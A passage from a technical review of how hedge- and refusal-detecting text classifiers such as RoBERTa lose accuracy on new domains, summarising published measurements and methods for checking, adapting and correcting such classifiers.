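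In the earlier three-number example, with weights of (1.2, 0.8, −1.0) and a bias of −0.4, the classifier gave "I cannot help with that" a 0.94 probability of being a refusal. An error message from a computer program, a kind of text absent from training, might have the vector (3.0, 0.5, −0.5). Its score would be 3.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 4.1, which gives a probability of 0.98. This is higher than the real refusal's probability because the error message's vector lies further from the boundary. RoBERTa rescales its vectors in every layer, which keeps scores from growing without limit, but an unfamiliar text's vector can still be far from the boundary.

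Softmax has the same weakness because it has no output for "none of these". With two classes, scores of 6.2 and 2.7 give the first class a probability of 0.97. Scores of 0.2 and −3.3 give the same probability because they differ by the same amount, even if the lower scores mean the text has few features of either class.

Training also pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, because cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and the training set contains no unfamiliar texts with a target of 0.5 to counter this. ProtectAI's final training loss of 0.0121 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.99 for the correct label (e^−0.0121). A classifier that gives such extreme probabilities for almost every training text may well do the same for text unlike anything it was trained on. High average confidence on new text is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

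### What a held-out split cannot detect

The texts in a random held-out split come from the same joint distribution P_S(x, y) as the training texts. They have the same mix of wording, the same base rate and the same labelling rule, so none of the three shifts can appear. Any shortcut works as well on the held-out texts as it did in training.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how much a test on held-out data can miss. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same sentence pairs, changing only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. On held-out pairs, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two versions agreed on 93.1% of labels on average.

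The researchers then tested the same versions on pairs designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails. In one type, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the versions, while guessing would score 50%. The versions' held-out scores were all within 1.2 points of each other, so they were almost no help in choosing a version that had learned more than the shortcut.

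A newer encoder can rely less on one shortcut but still rely on another. On the full set of such test pairs, which also includes pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa models averaged 74.5% accuracy and their BERT models about 52%. RoBERTa had no such advantage in classifying toxic comments. The researchers divided the test comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, such as a religion or race. BERT was right on 92.6% of all comments but 59.0% in its worst group, and RoBERTa was right on 55.7% in its worst group.

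## How much accuracy falls: measurements for hedging and refusal

In published tests of hedge detection, the effect of moving to new text has ranged from a small gain in F1 to a loss of more than 80 points on a 100-point scale. One refusal classifier's F1 fell from 0.954 to 0.372. These figures come from related tasks. None of the studies trained RoBERTa-base to label single sentences of model output as hedges or refusals and then tested it on another topic, text from a newer model, another language or a reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer).

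Researchers measure the loss in two ways, and the answers can be far apart:

- The drop compares one classifier's score on source text with its score on target text. It includes any difference in how hard the two kinds of text are to label.
- The gap compares two classifiers on the same target text, one trained on source labels and the other on target labels. It estimates what target labels would have gained, but it also depends on how many labels each classifier had.

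### Hedges in science, news and Wikipedia

Szarvas and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell for ten pairs of source and target domains. Their classifier was a conditional random field, an older statistical model that labels the words of a sentence in sequence. It used features such as word stems and parts of speech to identify words that signal uncertainty, and a sentence counted as uncertain if it contained at least one such word. The table gives F1 for sentences.

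| Source | Target | Trained on source | Trained on target | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology papers and abstracts | Wikipedia | 74.2 | 87.4 | −13.2 |
| Wikipedia | Biology papers | 75.1 | 84.4 | −9.3 |
| Biology papers and abstracts | News | 70.5 | 77.1 | −6.6 |
| Blood-cell abstracts | Fruit-fly papers | 79.1 | 85.1 | −6.0 |
| Blood-cell abstracts | Bioinformatics papers | 70.5 | 74.5 | −4.0 |
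| Wikipedia | News | 74.8 | 77.1 | −2.3 |
| Bioinformatics and blood-cell papers | Fruit-fly papers | 83.5 | 85.1 | −1.6 |
| Blood-cell abstracts | Blood-cell papers | 82.9 | 80.2 | +2.7 |
| Fruit-fly and blood-cell papers | Bioinformatics papers | 77.6 | 74.5 | +3.1 |
| Bioinformatics and fruit-fly papers | Blood-cell papers | 85.9 | 80.2 | +5.7 |

The average loss is only 3.2 points, but that figure combines a loss from unfamiliar text with a gain from extra training data. In the three pairs where the source-trained classifier scored higher, it had between 1.8 and 8.2 times as many training sentences as the target-trained classifier. When the source was biology and the target was Wikipedia, the two classifiers had similar amounts of data, and the loss was 13.2 points.

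The classifiers transferred much worse for some kinds of uncertainty than for others. On Wikipedia, the classifier trained on biology scored 48.8 at finding words that attribute a belief to someone, such as "think" and "allege", while the one trained on Wikipedia scored 89.2. On biology text, the score for words that mark something as under investigation fell from 72.9 with the biology-trained classifier to 36.5 with the Wikipedia-trained one. The classifiers transferred better for words of plain possibility, such as "may". In news, the biology-trained classifier scored 70.9 on these words, compared with 65.4 for the news-trained one. A hedge classifier could therefore have a respectable overall score on a new kind of model output and still miss most hedges of one type.

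The classifier trained on biology text wrongly flagged "or" as a sign of uncertainty in news and Wikipedia articles, because "or" often signals uncertainty in biology. It also wrongly flagged "may" in the quotation "Well may we say", because its training data contained too few examples of "may" without uncertainty. The classifier trained on Wikipedia labeled that sentence correctly.

These losses would probably have been larger without a step that Szarvas and colleagues took first. They relabelled their three text collections under one scheme, which removed most of the concept shift. They also trained classifiers on labelled source and target text together, which raised the average F1 to 84.0. Because the training data included labelled target text, this result measures adaptation rather than transfer.

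### Articles about genetically modified crops

In *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) examined whether scientists or journalists hedge more when writing about genetically modified crops. They counted known hedge phrases in each training sentence and used the counts to train a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. The training sentences came from CoNLL-2010, a public hedge detection competition that used biomedical writing and Wikipedia.

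Two annotators then labelled a sample of sentences on the new topic. They agreed on 153 sentences, 75 from scientific abstracts and 78 from newspaper articles.

| Training text | F1 on source text | F1 on the new topic | Precision on the new topic | Recall on the new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 87.8 | 60 | 54 | 68 |
| Wikipedia | 69.6 | 45 | 38 | 54 |
| Both | 72.0 | 34 | 21 | 93 |

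The drops range from 25 to 38 points. About 24% of the 153 sentences were hedged, so flagging every sentence as hedged would have given an F1 of 39, higher than that of the classifier trained on both collections. Combining the collections probably hurt performance because they label different things. The Wikipedia labels also cover "weasel words", vague attributions such as "some people claim", and the annotators marked phrases as specific as "people of the jewish tradition". Fragments of such phrases also appear in ordinary sentences.

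Choi and colleagues had too few labels to train a classifier on the new topic for comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from the domain. They did choose new settings for the biomedical classifier using the 153 test sentences themselves, which gives a rough upper limit for their method. F1 rose from 65 to 79 on the scientific abstracts but stayed at about 56 on the newspaper articles. Better settings could therefore make up for some of the difference between biomedical papers and other abstracts, but not for the difference between biomedical papers and journalism. The whole test had only about 37 hedged sentences, though, so differences of a few points mean little.

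The errors were large enough to change the answer to the original question. By hand count, 20% of the sentences in abstracts and 28% of those in newspapers were hedged, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team then ran two versions of the classifier over the full collections of about 5,600 and 36,800 sentences:

| Method | Abstracts | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels (153 sentences) | 20% | 28% |
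| Biomedical classifier | 16% | 19% |
| The same, with new settings | 15% | 14% |

The biomedical classifier found significantly more hedging in newspapers, but the version with new settings found no significant difference. Choi and colleagues rightly drew no conclusion from either result.

Sentence length was one source of error. The sentences the classifier wrongly flagged averaged 35 words and the hedges it missed averaged 22, because a long sentence is more likely to contain a listed phrase. The same bias would make a language model that writes long sentences appear to hedge more than it does.

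### RoBERTa on papers and reviews

In *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, Britto and Khandelwal (2020) tested the transformers RoBERTa-base, BERT and XLNet. The models labelled each word as a hedge cue or not, so the scores are for words, not sentences. The text came from biomedical abstracts (11,871 sentences), full biomedical papers (2,670 sentences) and the SFU Review Corpus. The table gives RoBERTa's F1, averaged over five runs.

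| Trained on | Tested on abstracts | Tested on full papers | Tested on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 90.3 | 78.0 | 35.1 |
| Full papers | 86.2 | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Reviews | 55.6 | 52.1 | 89.5 |

Because every dataset serves as both source and target, the table gives both the drop and the gap. RoBERTa trained on abstracts scored 12.3 points lower on full papers than on abstracts. But RoBERTa trained on full papers scored only 79.3 on them, so the gap between the two models is 1.3 points. Most of the drop seems to reflect how hard the papers are to label, or how few labelled papers there were to learn from. The drop alone would greatly exaggerate what RoBERTa lost by moving from abstracts to papers.

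Both measures fall sharply between biomedical writing and reviews. On reviews, RoBERTa lost 55 points when trained on abstracts and 59 when trained on full papers. Differences in language probably don't explain the whole drop, because Britto and Khandelwal found a similar pattern when they ran the same kind of test on negation, where the important words ("not", "no") are common in every genre. RoBERTa trained on biomedical abstracts scored 75.0 on a collection of Sherlock Holmes stories but 28.4 on the reviews. When trained on the stories, it scored 69.1 on the abstracts and 22.9 on the reviews. English negation can't differ that much between reviews and the other two genres. Something about the review data, such as how it divides text into words or how its annotators marked cues, probably lowered these scores, and it would have lowered the hedging scores on reviews as well.

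The results in the other direction may be a better guide to how much scores fall when the genre changes a lot. RoBERTa trained on reviews scored 55.6 on abstracts and 52.1 on full papers, 34 to 37 points below its score on reviews. The gaps are 35 and 27 points. BERT and XLNet scored somewhat higher, at about 61 on abstracts and 59 on papers.

Among the three models trained on abstracts, XLNet had the highest F1 on abstracts (93.7) but the lowest on reviews (10.8), so a high score on the training domain did not indicate good transfer.

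Classifiers transferred worse at recognising hedges than at finding the words a hedge affects. Britto and Khandelwal tested the second task by giving RoBERTa the location of the hedging cue. A version trained on abstracts scored 96.5 on abstracts, 92.6 on papers and 74.7 on reviews. The structure of hedged sentences seems to vary less between genres than the words used to hedge do.

The study also includes joint training, in which a model learns from several datasets at once. RoBERTa trained on abstracts and reviews together scored 86.1 on reviews, but this says nothing about transfer, since reviews were part of its training data. Only the combinations that leave out the test dataset measure transfer:

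| Test dataset | Best single source | The two other datasets together |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 86.2 | 82.5 |
| Full papers | 78.0 | 72.1 |
| Reviews | 35.1 | 27.5 |

Adding a second source made RoBERTa worse in all three cases, which is poor support for the common advice to pool as many sources as possible. The joint scores are averages of only three runs, so one bad run could have affected them. The RoBERTa figures also don't support Britto and Khandelwal's conclusion that joint training helps every model on each dataset. Training on all three datasets changed RoBERTa's scores on the biomedical text by less than 1.5 points and lowered its score on reviews from 89.5 to 62.5.

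### How assertive a text sounds

One study extends the evidence from human writing to model output. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how assertive a text sounds, and tried the certainty model that Pei and Jurgens had trained on scientific findings. Fourteen people rated 800 texts from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 10 (leaving no room for doubt). Each rater's scores typically had a correlation of about 0.7 with the average. The texts came in equal numbers from five sources:

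- scientific findings from Pei and Jurgens's own dataset
- persuasive arguments by people and language models, collected by Anthropic
- readers' comments on *The Globe and Mail*, a Canadian newspaper
- posts from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit
- explanations by Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, of whether political claims are true.

The researchers trained each model on four sources and tested it on the fifth, except for two that they tested without this training: the off-the-shelf science model and a version of GPT-4o that received only the raters' instructions. The table gives the mean squared error, so lower is better. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

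| Model | Science | Arguments | Comments | Reddit | Llama output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model, off the shelf | 0.83 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Science model, retrained | 2.08 | 2.60 | 1.54 | 4.26 | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 2.14 | 1.85 | 2.06 | 1.79 | 2.05 | 1.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on rounded scores | 1.53 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
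| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned on rounded scores | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.36 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on rounded scores | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.08 |

Ghafouri and colleagues standardised the scores but don't explain exactly how. If they scaled the human ratings to a variance of 1, always guessing the average rating would give an error of about 1, and only the 11-billion-parameter Llama model had a lower error than that on all five sources.

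The off-the-shelf science model had an error of 0.83 on scientific findings, the kind of text it was trained on, and roughly two to three times as much on the four sources that were new to it. Retraining raised the average error on those four sources from 1.93 to 2.42. The error fell on newspaper comments (from 1.92 to 1.54) and Llama output (from 1.56 to 1.29), but it rose on the persuasive arguments and nearly doubled on Reddit posts.

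Retraining also made the model worse at scientific findings, which it had handled well. When science was the held-out source, the error on these findings rose from 0.83 to 2.08, so training on up to 640 texts from other sources undid much of the original training. The figure of 4.26 for Reddit looks like the result of a failed training run, and repeated runs might have given a better average. Small differences in the table are also unreliable because there were only 160 texts per source.

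GPT-4o given only instructions had a lower average error than the science model or either of the small Llama models. A large model that relies on written instructions has no source domain in the usual sense, which may be why it performed better when the type of text changed. But all three versions of GPT-4o did worst on the Llama explanations, the only source that consists entirely of model output, so their results on human writing would have overstated how well they scored another model's text.

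Ghafouri and colleagues tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o scorer on more model output in a separate survey. They had GPT-4 explain its verdicts on political claims, then had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation. A sample of 467 Americans rated the results. The scorer could distinguish hedged explanations from firm ones but could hardly rank the hedged ones. Its rank correlation with the Americans' ratings was 0.59 overall, 0.40 among the originals, 0.37 among the more assertive versions, and only 0.05 among the less assertive versions. Correlations within a group are usually lower because the texts differ less, but that doesn't explain why the correlation was so much lower for the less assertive versions than for the other two groups.

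### Refusal classifiers on another developer's test

The most detailed comparison for refusal is on natong19's model card. The developer ran five classifiers on 5,800 replies, half labelled as refusals.

| Classifier | Refusals caught (of 2,900) | Others wrongly flagged (of 2,900) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| natong19's refusal classifier | 2,875 | 25 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.991 |
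| Minos | 2,782 | 103 | 96.4% | 95.9% | 0.962 |
| An earlier version of natong19's classifier | 2,245 | 2 | 99.9% | 77.4% | 0.872 |
| natong19's moralisation classifier | 1,888 | 146 | 92.8% | 65.1% | 0.765 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 664 | 8 | 98.8% | 22.9% | 0.372 |

ProtectAI reports an F1 of 0.954 on its own evaluation set, where its classifier caught 98.1% of refusals. On this test set, it caught 22.9%. The whole loss is in recall, since the false-alarm rate fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Prior shift can't be the cause, because refusals make up half of this test set and only about 12% of ProtectAI's, and a higher base rate helps precision. With its original recall and false-alarm rate, the classifier would have had an F1 of about 0.985 here.

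natong19's broader definition of refusal, which includes disclaimers, moralising and unsolicited advice, would produce this pattern. A classifier that kept to a narrower definition would miss such replies without raising more false alarms. Suppose it still caught 98.1% of the plain refusals and nothing else. Its 664 hits would then imply about 677 plain refusals, or 23% of the class, and the other 77% would have to be disclaimers, moralising and advice.

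The narrow definition used for ProtectAI's classifier is unlikely to explain all of its misses, because Minos also has a narrow definition and caught 95.9% of the same replies. If three quarters of those replies merely carried a disclaimer or a lecture, Minos should have missed most of that group. Either Minos flags such replies despite its stated definition, or many of the 2,236 replies that ProtectAI's classifier missed are plain refusals in wording it had not learned. The moralisation classifier's recall of 65.1% suggests that moralising is common in the test set, but that classifier may also respond to ordinary refusals.

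The labels may also favour Minos, which could have been one of the classifiers that voted on them. natong19 also used the earlier version of the refusal classifier in the last round of data selection. That version still missed 655 of the final refusals, so even two versions by the same developer disagreed about a large part of the refusal class.

Input format could matter too, since ProtectAI's classifier is designed to take the reply without the prompt. If natong19 included the prompts, long ones could have pushed part of the reply past the classifier's 512-token limit, and the input would have contained turn markers it wasn't trained on. If natong19 gave it only the replies, it had less information than the other classifiers. The card doesn't show which format natong19 used.

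Much of the drop is therefore likely to be concept shift, but the published counts don't show how much. Sorting a few hundred of the 2,236 missed replies into plain refusals, disclaimers, moralising and advice could show this. The answer matters when choosing a classifier, because ProtectAI's classifier flagged 11.6% of the 5,800 replies and Minos flagged 49.7%. The lower figure might be more accurate for a researcher who counts only plain refusals.

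Other evidence on refusal is more limited. *CompOrca* also found very low recall for published refusal classifiers, but it tested them on a broad category of noncompliance that many of them were not built to detect. The study of Chinese models trained an encoder on Qwen's replies and applied it to replies from three other models, but without the human labels needed to measure how much accuracy it lost.

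### RoBERTa as a detector of machine-written text

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026) provides larger and cleaner benchmark measurements of RoBERTa-base, although for a different task. It trained encoders to tell whether a person or a language model had written an answer. That task requires detecting the writer's style, which a hedge classifier should ignore. The drops in accuracy may therefore differ in size for hedging or refusal, but the same encoder could fail in similar ways.

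The benchmark uses two datasets of questions and answers. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's on finance, medicine and other subjects, and ELI5 pairs answers from a Reddit forum with ones written by Mistral 7B. Baidya and colleagues matched the human and machine answers for length so that classifiers couldn't use it to tell them apart. The table gives accuracy on test sets in which half of the texts were machine-written.

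| Encoder | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 96.8% | 79.7% | 96.5% | 90.5% |
| BERT-base | 90.4% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 85.5% |
| DistilBERT | 95.0% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 87.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 86.4% | 84.9% | 96.1% | 87.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 88.9% | 57.3% | 77.9% | 77.5% |

RoBERTa trained on HC3 was the most accurate of the five on HC3 but only fourth on ELI5, where its accuracy fell 17 points to 79.7%. It still ranked the ELI5 texts well, with an AUROC (the probability that a random machine-written text scores higher than a random human one) of 0.974, down from 0.999 on HC3. Accuracy fell because the threshold no longer suited the scores. The average score for human answers rose from 0.06 on HC3 to 0.41 on ELI5, while machine answers stayed near 1.00. The ELI5 accuracy therefore implies that RoBERTa wrongly flagged about 40% of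 the human answers. A hedge classifier that failed in the same way would greatly overstate the hedging rate, even though it still ranked sentences almost correctly.

The topic can't explain all of those false alarms, because about 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, and RoBERTa's training data included thousands of human answers from that forum. Differences in how the two datasets were prepared, such as spacing or punctuation, could have caused some of the false alarms, much as curly apostrophes can make a keyword rule miss a match.

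DeBERTa-v3 did worst, although its design did well in the comparison of French encoders. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on ELI5, barely better than guessing. Baidya and colleagues trained it for only one epoch and could not use the reduced numerical precision they used for the other encoders, so the result may reflect the training more than the design. It does show that using a newer encoder doesn't by itself prevent accuracy from falling in a new domain.

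Simpler methods matched RoBERTa on the source dataset, HC3, but their AUROC fell more than RoBERTa's on ELI5. It fell from 0.9996 to 0.863 for boosted trees that used more than 60 measures of style, and from 0.9995 to 0.830 for a small neural network that detected short word patterns. Matching RoBERTa on source text is therefore a weak reason to prefer a simpler model if the classifier will have to label other kinds of text.

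Baidya and colleagues tested the detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers on text from five open models, with 200 answers per model and dataset. On HC3 questions, RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993. It did worse when the questions changed too, with an AUROC of 0.858 on ELI5 answers by Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. To catch 95% of those answers, it would have had to flag 41% of the human ones, compared with 3% for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to HC3 questions.

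Baidya and colleagues conclude that the domain is a bigger obstacle than the model that wrote the text. RoBERTa's results support this, but the two effects are hard to separate in DeBERTa's. On ELI5, DeBERTa's AUROC was 0.876 for text by Mistral 7B and between 0.499 and 0.607 for text by the five other models, so the model that wrote the text clearly mattered too.

They also checked whether detectors lose more accuracy on models whose text is less like ChatGPT's. They measured the distance between the texts with three formulas applied to DeBERTa's vectors. All six correlations between distance and the fall in AUROC were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44, so greater distance went with smaller losses. Only one was statistically significant, so this reverse relationship is doubtful too. The two Qwen models were the closest to ChatGPT by most of these measures but caused the largest losses, so distance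 would have been a poor guide to which models to check first.

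## Checking, adapting and correcting a classifier for new text

Accuracy on new text is hard to predict, so a team needs to measure it there before reporting any rate. The basic check has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the text that the study will describe.
2. Have people label the sample under the study's own definition, without seeing the classifier's labels.
3. Run the classifier on the same sample.
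4. Calculate precision and recall separately for each topic, model or language in the study.

A sample of difficult or suspicious cases helps find errors but gives misleading scores. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited an automatic scorer that detects unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The scorer's F1 was 0.67 on a sample enriched with hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one.

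The team also has to keep these labels apart from any it uses to retrain the classifier or choose a threshold. Otherwise, the check will overstate the classifier's accuracy on the remaining text.

### How many labels the check needs

The precision of a recall estimate depends on how many true refusals the sample contains, not on its total size. Suppose 400 replies include 20 refusals and the classifier finds 18 of them. The measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70% to 97%. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives this interval:

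(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share (0.9), n is the number of refusals (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows how slowly the interval narrows as n grows, and how many random replies the team would have to label to find n refusals.

| Refusals found | 95% interval for recall | Replies to label if 5% are refusals | Replies to label if 1% are refusals |
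|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% | 400 | 2,000 |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% | 8,000 | 40,000 |

Even if the classifier wrongly flags none of the 380 non-refusals, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%. On text where only 1% of replies are refusals, that rate would produce about as many false flags as there are refusals.

The formula treats every item as independent, but sentences from the same reply often share wording. A team that labels sentences should therefore sample whole replies and use a cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly redraws entire replies at random from the sample and measures how much the result varies.

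### Sampling when the class is rare

Stratified sampling divides the text into groups, samples each at its own rate, and weights the results by group size. In a hypothetical example, a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 replies as refusals, and the team can label 1,000 replies.

| Group | Replies | Labelled | Refusals among those labelled | Estimated refusals in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 |
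| Not flagged | 98,000 | 800 | 8 (1%) | 980 |

The estimated refusal rate is 2,180 / 100,000, or about 2.2%. Precision is 60%, and recall is 1,200 / 2,180, or 55%. Omitting the weights would give a recall of 120 / 128, or 94%, because the sample contains a much larger share of the flagged replies than of the others.

Stratifying in this way makes the estimate of precision much more certain, since a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 flagged replies. It does little to improve the estimate of recall. The eight missed refusals in the sample are consistent with about 500 to 1,900 in the whole unflagged group, which puts recall between 38% and 71%.

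Splitting the unflagged replies again by classifier score can help. Suppose 8,000 of them have middling scores and 10% of these are refusals, compared with 0.2% of the other 90,000. Labelling 400 replies from each part, instead of 800 drawn at random from the whole, would reduce the standard error of the estimated number of missed refusals from about 345 to 234. The team still needs to sample the low-scoring part, because it would contain any refusals that the classifier confidently missed.

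### Separate scores and held-out domains

A single score for all the text can hide errors that distort a comparison. If two models each refuse 10% of prompts and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a classifier with 90% recall on one model and 60% on the other would measure refusal rates of 9.9% and 6.9%, a three-point difference caused entirely by the classifier's unequal recall.

Crayton found signs of this problem in replies from six models under six kinds of prompt. The overall F1 was 0.92, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) to 33.3% (7 of 21), depending on the kind of prompt. With so few replies, these differences could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 20% and 30% would take about 292 negative examples per kind of prompt.

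A larger check on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. Measured with the scorer, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral follow-up. Measured with the reference labels, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Another language model, Mistral Large 3, produced those labels, so the study measures disagreement between two automatic methods, not error against human labels.

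If the target text doesn't exist yet, a team can estimate the likely drop in performance by holding out whole domains. It trains on all but one topic or model, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It should report every result, because a failure on one domain may not show in the average. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used this method on classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Several standard remedies, including reweighting examples and balancing classes, didn't close the gap.

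### Adding labels from the new domain

If the check shows that accuracy is too low, the most direct remedy is to label some of the new text. These labels can correct for both unfamiliar wording and a changed definition. Goh and colleagues note that public refusal classifiers learn from generic data and may need further fine-tuning to recognise a particular application's refusals.

The clearest measurement of how much annotation this saves in hedge detection comes from Szarvas and colleagues. They compared three ways to prepare a classifier for a new field or genre:

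| Labelled target sentences | Source data | Approximate F1 on cue words |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 60–70 |
| About 3,000 | No | 70–80 |
| About 1,000 | Yes, with domain adaptation | 70–80 |

Domain adaptation therefore saved about 2,000 labels, or two thirds of the work. At 19 seconds per label, the speed in the labelling project described earlier, that is about 10.5 hours for each annotator.

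Their adaptation method, which Hal Daumé III had proposed in 2007, gives the classifier two copies of every feature. One copy is active in all sentences and the other only in sentences from the target domain. The classifier can then learn from biology papers that "or" often signals uncertainty, and use the target-only copy to cancel that association in news.

Adding source data helped more when less target data was available. On average, it raised sentence F1 by 3.4 points over training on the target data alone. The gain was 8.4 points for papers on blood cells, which had few target sentences, and only 0.2 for Wikipedia, which had many. In news, most of the improvement on words of possibility came from the first 100 to 400 target sentences, while scores for words that attribute beliefs, such as "allege", kept rising with more sentences.

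These results are from 2012 and were obtained with a conditional random field, so the exact numbers may not hold for encoders. An encoder has no list of features to copy, so the usual equivalent is to fine-tune it on source and target labels together, or on the source first and then the target. The learning curves from Pecher and colleagues suggest that a few hundred target labels could be useful for a yes-or-no decision.

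### Training on several domains together

The evidence on joint training is mixed for transformers. Britto and Khandelwal trained three models to find hedge cues in full biomedical papers and then added other datasets to the training data. The table gives F1 on the biomedical papers.

| Training data | RoBERTa | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full papers only | 79.3 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Papers and biomedical abstracts | 79.4 | 88.2 | 92.1 |
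| Papers and product reviews | 73.3 | 82.8 | 89.4 |
| All three | 80.7 | 82.8 | 93.8 |

XLNet gained up to 10.6 points. RoBERTa gained at most 1.4 points, and lost six when the extra data was reviews. BERT gained about 6.5 points from the abstracts, but only about one point from the reviews or from both datasets together. The joint scores are averages of only three runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

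Joint training can also lower scores. On the reviews dataset, XLNet scored 92.4 when trained on reviews alone and 65.5 when trained on all three datasets. BERT fell from 92.7 to 79.0. One possible reason is that the datasets follow different annotation conventions, which would have given the models conflicting labels.

A team with labels from several domains should therefore train the classifier with and without each extra source, compare the versions on labelled text from the target domain, and keep only the sources that raise the score.

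### Further pre-training on unlabelled text

Further pre-training continues the masked-word task on text from the new domain before fine-tuning on labels. It needs a large collection of target text and computing time, but no annotation. RoBERTa's original training text predates public chatbots, so further pre-training could teach it how phrases such as "As an AI language model" are typically used.

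The method mainly addresses covariate shift. Unlabelled text contains no information about how a new study defines a refusal, so the method can't correct concept shift. It also can't remove a shortcut if the labelled examples used afterwards still favour it.

It is uncertain how much further pre-training would improve a hedging classifier. In the nearest comparison, SciBERT, which was pre-trained on scientific papers, was not significantly better than RoBERTa-base at rating the certainty of scientific findings. This evidence is indirect because the two models also differ in other ways, but it gives little reason to choose further pre-training over labelling a few hundred target sentences.

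### Moving the threshold

Sometimes a classifier still ranks new text well but assigns scores that are too high or too low overall. RoBERTa did this when detecting machine-written answers in a second dataset. Changing the threshold can fix much of this problem and needs fewer labels than retraining, because it involves choosing only one number.

The team can calculate the new threshold under pure prior shift. In the earlier example, a fall in refusals from 12% to 1% of replies multiplied the odds that a given reply is a refusal by 0.074. A reply then needs source odds of 13.5 to 1 to have an even chance of being a refusal, so the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.93. This calculation requires the classifier's outputs to be accurate probabilities on the source text, which fine-tuning doesn't guarantee.

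In other cases, the team has to choose the threshold on labelled target text that contains both classes in their natural proportions. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, used one test set with no safe examples, and the threshold with the highest F1 on that set flagged 100% of safe text. A more balanced threshold wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe text. Its macro F1 was 0.952 on ordinary text but only 0.496 on the adversarial set, and no single threshold suited both.

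Reporting a rate requires a threshold that balances false alarms and misses, and that threshold may differ between models. Using the same threshold for all of them can distort their ranking.

### Sending doubtful text to a person or a judge

A classifier can also abstain, leaving some texts unlabelled and passing them to a person or an LLM judge. The simplest rule is to abstain when the classifier's predicted probability is between, say, 0.2 and 0.8. This catches errors on borderline wording, such as a sentence that is half refusal and half advice.

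Reviewing only the replies with doubtful scores misses confident errors, which can be common on new text because a classifier can give an extreme score to text unlike any of its training examples. Suppose a classifier mislabels 600 of 10,000 replies, and 800 replies fall in the doubtful band. If 200 of those 800 have wrong labels, reviewers can correct them, but the other 400 errors remain among the 9,200 replies that nobody reviews.

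A second rule is to pass on any text that differs from the training data, whatever its score. To find such text, the team can measure how far each text's vector lies from the nearest training examples, or train another classifier to separate source text from target text. Both methods detect any difference, including a new topic that doesn't affect the label. In the study of machine-written text described earlier, losses were smaller for models whose writing was further from the training data, which is the opposite of the pattern this rule relies on.

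Disagreement between several classifiers is another possible signal. In *Jagged Judges*, it worked better than other low-cost signals for finding unstable verdicts from LLM judges. But encoders fine-tuned on the same data may share the same shortcut and so agree on the wrong label.

Abstention also changes the error rates the team needs to measure. Crayton's scorer used rules for clear cases and sent ambiguous ones to a judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the audit of hard cases, F1 was 0.76 on replies labelled by the rules and 0.55 on those sent to the judge. The judge received harder replies, so these figures don't show that the rules were better. But they do mean two models can have different overall error rates just because the scorer sends more of one model's replies to the judge. The team therefore has to test the whole procedure on a random sample, including texts the classifier labelled with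 high confidence.

### Correcting a reported rate

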